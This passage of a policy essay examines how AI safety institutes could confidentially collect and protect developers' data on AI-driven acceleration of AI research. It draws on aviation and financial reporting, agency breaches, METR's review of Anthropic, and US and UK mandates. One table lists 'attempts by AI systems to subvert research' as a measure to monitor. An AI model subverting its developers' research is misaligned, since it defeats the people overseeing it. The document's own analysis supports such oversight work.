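NASA has received more than 2 million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, or roughly 40,000 a year. The public can search a database of anonymous ones, though fewer than 20% of reports go into it, as the FAA's *Business Rules* note. (The FAA also helps pay for the system, so NASA's independence has limits.)

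The 40,000 reports a year are not directly comparable with PCII's 290, because a pilot can describe a near miss in half an hour, while a full account of a refinery's weak points might take weeks. But pilots who report also get protection from a penalty they might otherwise face. A refinery's owner got only a promise that sharing a secret would not make things worse. This difference in incentives seems to explain the gap better than the wording of the confidentiality rules, which are stricter for PCII.

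### Three breaches

Companies that list their shares in the United States file their results through EDGAR, a system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can send a test filing first to check that the final one will go through, and some put their real, unpublished earnings in the test. In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker broke into EDGAR and took these files. Traders working with him bought and sold shares before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October, making at least $4.1 million, according to the SEC (2019). The SEC reported that a court entered a default judgment against the hacker and one of the traders in July 2021.

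SEC chairman Clayton (2017) told senators that the hacker had probably exploited a defect in custom software. Staff patched the defect soon after discovering it, without working out what the hacker had taken. The agency disclosed the intrusion only in September 2017, after its leaders had learned that traders might have profited from it. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Clayton Reveals Cyber Breach in EDGAR* (2017) reported that one of the agency's own commissioners had only recently heard about the intrusion. The companies could have avoided the loss by putting invented numbers in their test filings.

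In December 2020, while reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed that hackers had stolen documents from it. The EMA found that the breach was limited to one IT application and that the hackers mainly targeted data on COVID-19 products. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna confirmed that the hackers had seen documents from their submissions, according to *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021). Internal emails about the vaccine reviews then appeared online.

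The EMA first warned that the hackers had manipulated some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. After a closer look, it said that the individual emails were authentic, but the hackers had picked messages from different people, combined them and added their own titles. A leak like this is hard to answer because the agency can show that an email is misleading only by publishing more of the confidential discussion around it. An AI institute would have the same problem if someone leaked three alarming lines from a 40,000-message set of test transcripts.

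The third breach was at CISA, the agency that advises the rest of the US government on preventing breaches. Its Chemical Security Assessment Tool held the security plans of high-risk chemical plants, including the quantities of dangerous chemicals they stored and the alarms and barriers that protected them. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got in through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti and installed a program for running commands on it. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that the stored data was encrypted, that the intruder could not reach the keys, and that investigators found no sign that any data had been taken.

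CISA still had to treat this as a major incident because so many people's data was at risk. In June it notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many were plant workers whose details employers had submitted for checks against terrorist lists. CISA had never collected the workers' addresses, so it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning.

The agency had lost the power to collect any of this on 28 July 2023, when Congress let the chemical program's legal authority expire, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Laws and Regulations*. Six months later, the files were still on a system that an intruder could reach. An AI institute could easily be in the same position if its mandate lapsed or its agreement with a developer ended. Setting a deletion date in advance would help, because nobody would have to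 remember to make the decision later.

The breach may also have affected the PCII program. The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise* cites an unnamed source who said the other affected system was the Infrastructure Protection Gateway. CISA would not confirm this. SC Magazine noted that the gateway had been renamed the CISA Gateway in 2020, and CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) describes it as part of the support for the PCII program. If the source was right, the strictest rules on use in American law did not keep an intruder out of this system.

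### What an AI institute could copy

| Feature | Borrowed from | What an institute would need |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts, tracking numbers and a log of every recipient | PCII | Its own decision |
| Prompt notice to the developer after a leak | PCII | Its own decision |
| No use for other regulation without the developer's consent | PCII | A statute, or an enforceable contract with the whole government |
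| Ban on private use of a secret, even after leaving the job | FDA | A statute |
| Secrecy for the institute's own findings | Bank supervision | A new FOIA exemption |
| Full data from every company | FDA and bank supervision | Power to refuse approval or to inspect |
| Lighter penalties for those who report | Aviation | A regulator with penalties to waive |
| A collector separate from the enforcer | Aviation | A second agency that developers trust |
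| Removal of names | Aviation | Many similar companies |

The US institute could adopt the first two features almost immediately. Numbering each file and recording who opens it would take little effort, and the developer could then ask where a particular document had gone. The ban on other uses would be more valuable but harder to get, because NIST cannot promise on its own that the Commerce Department's export-control officials will ignore what its testers know.

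Such a ban could also stop the government from acting on a developer's figures when many people would want it to, such as when they showed that the company's research was speeding up faster than anyone could test the results. One compromise would be to follow the aviation program, which gives generous protection for honest mistakes but none for crimes or accidents. An AI version might protect a company that reports a sudden acceleration but not one that hides it, and would have to spell out in advance which findings end the protection.

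The same program is not entirely voluntary, because pilots report partly to avoid license suspensions that the FAA could otherwise impose. The US and UK institutes cannot penalize developers, so they could not themselves offer to waive penalties in exchange for reports. The EU AI Office could, because it can impose fines.

Using a separate agency to collect reports, as the FAA does with NASA, might be easier to imitate. The US institute, like NASA, already has no power to punish anyone. But NASA and the FAA belong to different parts of the government, while the institute shares a department with officials who do have that power and used it against Anthropic in June 2026.

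### Can a table of three figures be anonymous?

Removing names protects AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written an account of a plane that nearly landed on the wrong runway, but the US institute has announced testing agreements with only five developers. A random guess about which of them sent an unsigned table would be right one time in five, and readers would have clues that let them do better.

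If the chief executive of the developer in the invented packet has told an interviewer that AI writes 90% of the company's research code, anyone who sees a table with no company name but 90% in the first column can identify the company. They then also learn the pace of its algorithmic gains and the share of its computing power that goes to automated research.

Publishing only averages would give companies' figures limited protection. Say the five developers report gains of 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 times the earlier pace, for an average of 1.36. The leading company can subtract its own figure, work out that its rivals average 1.25, and conclude that its lead is growing. If a sixth company joins the next quarter and the average rises to 1.40 while the others' figures stay about the same, the newcomer must have reported about 1.6 (6 × 1.40 − 5 × 1.36).

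Totals reveal more about individual companies when one or two dominate. If the five companies use 50, 30, 6, 3 and 1 units of computing power for automated research, and the institute publishes the total of 90, the second-largest can subtract its own 30. It then knows that the largest uses at most 60, only 20% above the true figure. Statistical agencies often withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely. An agency that required such estimates to be off by at least 25% would withhold this total.

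Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to a published result so that no single contributor's data changes it noticeably. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change one contributor could make. If there are five companies and each one's figure can lie between 1 and 3, one company can shift the average by up to 0.4. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the published figure would be off by about 0.4 on average, so a true 1.36 might easily come out as 1.0, meaning no acceleration, or 1.8, meaning a dramatic one. With 1,000 companies, the typical error would be only 0.002.

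Removing company names from its own copy would also make the institute's work harder. NASA can learn that a runway is badly lit without knowing which pilot reported it, but an institute looking for acceleration has to compare a company's latest table with its earlier ones and know whose records to check if the numbers look wrong. It could label the companies A to E, but its staff would probably know which was which after a few quarters.

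So an institute would have to keep the names and restrict who sees the tables. It could publish named figures after two years, as the Fed does, when they would be worth much less to a competitor. But a lot can change in two years. If the pace in the invented packet held, the same performance would take about a twelfth of the computing power by the time the public saw the figure of 1.8.

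## Are the institutes' mandates suited to monitoring AI self-acceleration?

The UK institute's founding purpose covers AI self-acceleration well, but the US institute's is an awkward fit. Whatever their mandates, both institutes have only the figures that developers choose to send them. The closest outside look so far came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic kept most of the evidence secret.

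### What a monitor would need

An institute can learn something useful from testing a model once, but a single quarter's acceleration figure is of little use because the question is whether the pace of research is changing. A monitor therefore needs the same internal figures repeatedly, defined the same way at every company, and someone has to check them. The figures also have to cover internal deployment, because a developer's best model may be speeding up the company's research for months before anyone outside can try it.

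*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures. Some are tests or staff surveys, and others come from records a company already keeps. The table lists six of them, with one way each could mislead.

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance | How fast algorithms and data are improving | More staff or bigger experiments can also cause gains |
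| Division of computing power among research activities | Whether more of it is going to AI researchers | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | One huge training run also raises it |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people are moving from writing code to checking it | Tracking software raises privacy problems, so staff may resist it |
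| AI's part in high-stakes research decisions | Whether people still choose the direction | It depends on what staff report |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | How much supervision the systems need | It counts only the attempts that somebody notices |

The full list includes measures for the invented packet's figures on algorithmic gains and computing power, but none for its first figure, the share of code that AI writes.

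Chan and colleagues advise governments to set up confidential reporting, starting with the two spending and computing measures, AI's part in big decisions, and subversion attempts. They suggest that governments might receive companies' figures only as industry-wide totals. This would protect the companies less than it seems to, because with so few leading developers, a competitor can often use a total to work out another company's figures. A total would also hide whether one company is pulling away from the rest, which is what a monitor most wants to know.

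### Why 90% of the code is not ten times the speed

When AI writes nine-tenths of a company's code, projects may speed up by much less than a factor of ten. Suppose coding used to take 40% of a project's time, as in the earlier example. If AI writes its share instantly and people write the last 10% of the code at their old speed, a project that used to need 100 hours takes 64 (4 for coding and 60 for everything else), which is 1.56 times as fast. Even if all the coding were instant, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

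This is Amdahl's law. If a part of the work that took up a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Here *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 10. Instant coding would make the whole project ten times as fast only if coding had originally taken up 90% of the time.

People also have to check the AI's code. If that takes 12 hours, the project needs 76 hours and the speedup falls to 1.32. But a company whose AI writes that much code probably uses it for other work too. If AI also halves the remaining 60 hours, and checking takes no time, the total drops to 34 hours and the speedup is 2.9. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code could therefore be working anywhere from about 1.3 to nearly 3 times as fast as before.

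Speeding up AI researchers does not speed up progress by the same proportion, because experiments also need chips. As a rough model, the pace of progress might be proportional to the square root of researchers' output multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same number of chips, researchers who work 1.56 times as fast would then make progress only 1.25 times as fast.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, who named computing power and the time experiments take to run as likely bottlenecks. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, since some new algorithms work at one scale but not the other. But AI could design better experiments and catch subtle bugs, which would save both computing power and time.

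### What the companies publish

OpenAI has released a good deal of its own data. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. Fortune (2026) highlighted that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

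A $300,000 salary comes to about $1,250 per working day. Agents cost about half that for the median researcher and more than five times that for a heavy user. A company-wide average would hide this difference, as would a yes-or-no answer about whether researchers use agents.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) post compared the cost of agents with the cost of labor and tracked researchers' time, code and experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The September announcement described tasks lasting days, but people were directing the agents then, so the two findings are consistent. But a government that received "several days" from one company and "46% at two to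 four hours" from another could easily rank them in the wrong order.

OpenAI also published a measure of how well its models predict a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity is, roughly, how surprised a model is by each new piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. (If the logarithms are natural ones, perplexity itself went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%.)

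Reporting this as research going seven times as fast would be a mistake, because training a much larger model on more data would also lower the score, with no help from AI researchers. There were only 13 models, and few of them came after the change. To separate the possible causes, a monitor would need to know at least how much computing power went into each model, and developers keep that kind of number confidential.

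Companies have also not said what they would do if their measures of productivity and agent use rose. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report on these measures, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's investigation is an example of monitoring by a well-informed outsider. A small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it also saw forecasts for a future model. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for self-acceleration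 that feeds on itself.) No public account shows either government institute receiving a comparable set of records.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. More tentatively, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

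The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A year of work would bring what used to take 13 months at the low end of that range and almost three years at the high end. Lorica also noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well it applies to messier work.

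The nonprofit METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and its stated reason was that this information could help other developers accelerate. METR had kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could not check METR's estimate, but they knew how much they were taking on trust. An institute could copy this arrangement.

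The investigation also showed why somebody should check what companies say about themselves. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a considerable speedup from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions were accurate, but readers could have taken the public one to mean a speedup of 1.3.

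Anthropic's wording mattered because the company had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

In an earlier check, in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had mistakenly counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR considered the survey weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was small. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

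METR's work still falls short of full monitoring because it covered one developer, at one time, by invitation. Anthropic could decline to take part next year, and OpenAI's published figures are not comparable enough to serve as a substitute. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it depended partly on what the company chose to show it.

### What tests of public models miss

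METR also tests models that anyone can use. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original data. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were still improving quickly at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

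An institute could run time-horizon tests without asking developers for any secrets, but the tests would not replace internal figures. One problem is that steady doubling of the time horizon does not always represent steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

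Research also involves judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, likewise found that the acceleration in public benchmarks was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use the results for training.

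Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a benchmark, but an official who relied on the outside estimate would greatly overstate what AI was doing in those companies.

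Relying on public models can also lead to the opposite mistake. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could see a steady pace with one sudden jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. That explanation no longer works once the recent internal models are included, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A testing program that begins when a company prepares a release would miss these models while the company kept them internal.

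### What the mandates say

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the US institute's security evaluations will "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for acceleration, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to include. A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by having it write some, but can't demonstrate acceleration that way, because acceleration happens to a company over several quarters and most of the danger lies in what the company might build next.

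NIST also describes the institute as industry's contact for testing "commercial" systems, and a model that a developer uses only internally is not on sale. (The word may not be meant so strictly, since the institute has tested plenty of unreleased models.)

Acceleration data fits better under a different part of the mandate, the instruction to assess the state of international competition in AI. How fast American developers are speeding up is clearly relevant to that. But a developer would have reason to dislike this justification, because if the institute collected the figures to compare countries, a trade official who wanted to use them could say they had been collected for that purpose.

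The British mandate is a closer match. The UK government gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and few surprises would be bigger than AI research suddenly going several times as fast. The minister's foreword also quoted I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design better machines, but the quotation was about the value of science fiction.

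The founding paper listed tracking AI's ability to create more powerful AI as a possible aim of the institute's evaluations, under the heading of loss of control. Evaluations test a system, but they do not give anyone a right to see a company's computing budget. The paper did propose that the institute help set up a clear process for companies to disclose information to "bodies responsible for public safety" where no regulator already had one. That wording leaves open which bodies would receive the information, and whether the institute would be one of them.

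Ministers wrote the British institute's mandate and officials wrote the American one, so either government could quickly add a sentence about AI self-acceleration. A later government could remove it just as quickly, which is a drawback because the monitoring program's value depends on an unbroken series of figures.

### What the institutes have measured so far

The UK institute has done the most relevant testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, and that two years later they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The institute also tested the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, and the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These results show that models could do a growing share of a researcher's work, but they do not show how much of that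 work any company had handed over to them.

In the United States, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, SP 2400-801. Uplift normally means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Researchers usually measure it with an experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI. Chan and colleagues' measures include a similar comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

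Experiments of this kind are useful because people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. A company that relied on its staff's estimates could have reported an acceleration when AI was slowing them down.

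But uplift studies measure how people perform on set tasks, not how much AI progress is accelerating. A company could double its researchers' output without doubling its progress if it ran short of chips. Uplift studies also get harder to run as automation spreads. No leading developer would forbid half its researchers to use AI for three months, and when agents work by themselves, there is no obvious group of people to compare them with. NIST's guidance could still help get companies to measure the same thing in the same way, but it cannot make them hand over the results.

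### Reports on internal use

California already requires something closer to monitoring. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of advanced models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law therefore covers models that a company has never released. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

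The confidentiality terms are better than any the two institutes have made public. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But the office is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes than for work on AI, and it would have to hire or borrow people who could tell whether a summary made sense.

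It may also receive the wrong information. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore report in good faith that the risk from internal use was low without giving any figures on acceleration. Anthropic's models of 15 July are an example of how this might happen. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

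New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The incident rule would not require a company to report that its research had doubled in speed if nothing had gone wrong.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors look at acceleration at all, a year is a long gap. At the pace in the invented packet, the computing power needed for a given level of performance would fall by more than two-thirds between audits.

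### Outside auditors and new powers

A White House agreement may bring in auditors sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises described at the time as "morally binding". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before the standards they are checking against are settled.

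A big advantage of using auditors as monitors is that they can read the raw records on the company's premises, compare them with computing bills, and give the government only a signed table. This would make up for privacy software's inability to verify the numbers it protects, and would keep the most valuable material away from the institute.

However, the company would choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts under that arrangement. Accountants also have detailed common rules about what counts as revenue, but no such rules exist for "research that AI did", so two honest auditors could sign tables that can't be compared. NIST is an obvious choice to write those rules because its main business is measurement.

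Congress could give the power to demand figures directly to the existing institute or to another government body. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have established the institute in law but left testing voluntary, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would create a compulsory evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply information on request, potentially including model weights and details of training, and could face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials could use this power to obtain acceleration data, but only if they specifically asked for it. The bill's strongest sanction, a ban on deploying a model, would matter much less to a company content to keep its best model in-house.

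Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026). A gradual speedup would almost never meet that test. The bill would also override some state laws. If those included SB 53's reports on internal use, the country would have less monitoring than it has now unless the federal government replaced them. Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

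Britain's institute still has no power to demand anything, although the governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models.

### Extend the remit, or use another body?

The best argument for giving the job to the existing institutes is that figures on acceleration mean little without test results to compare them with. If a developer reports that AI does a third of its research, but its models fail most research tasks, one of those measurements is flawed. The UK institute already has the test results and staff who have worked at developers. Giving the figures to an institute that already holds other secrets also avoids creating another place from which they could leak.

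However, the METR investigation suggests that a small team without a government's resources can do the work in a few months if the company opens its records. Access was the main constraint, so a new body with legal powers and a dozen good analysts might learn more than a large institute that relies on voluntary cooperation.

Combining monitoring with safety testing could also harm the testing. If sharing data and submitting models are both voluntary, a developer that resents questions about its computing budget can retaliate by withholding its next model. The institute would then have neither the figures nor the chance to find a dangerous flaw before release. It would be rash to risk a working testing program for figures that might arrive late or not at all. This objection mostly disappears if the law requires developers to supply the figures, since the institute would no longer depend on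 their goodwill to get them.

The worry about how officials would use the figures is more serious in the United States. The institute's mandate includes assessing competition, its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House, and it shares a department with the officials who forced Anthropic to suspend two models. A separate body would have some independence from these duties and officials, as NASA does when it collects pilots' reports for the aviation regulator.

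The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, already works under unusually strict limits on how it can use data. It conducts a compulsory survey of companies' research spending, and federal law forbids it to use individual answers for anything except statistics. Employees who disclose them can go to prison for up to five years. Questions on computing and automated research would fit well in this survey, and export-control officials elsewhere in the department could not see the answers.

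Those limits would also make the bureau poorly suited to warning of a sudden acceleration. It could not tell the president or the institute that one company had just tripled its pace, and with only a handful of leading developers, it probably could not publish a total either. Any monitor that promises enough confidentiality to satisfy everyone who sends it data would have the same problem. A law would have to specify the exception in advance. For instance, it could require the monitor to tell a few specified officials when a company's figure passes a set level, and allow them to use that information to order closer testing but not to set trade policy.

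Until such a law passes, Congress could subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted version of METR's report, a cruder option that Mowshowitz endorsed. This would need no new agency and could happen within weeks. But it would produce only one set of figures from one company, and the committee that received them would be free to make them public, which might make other developers less willing to give METR access.
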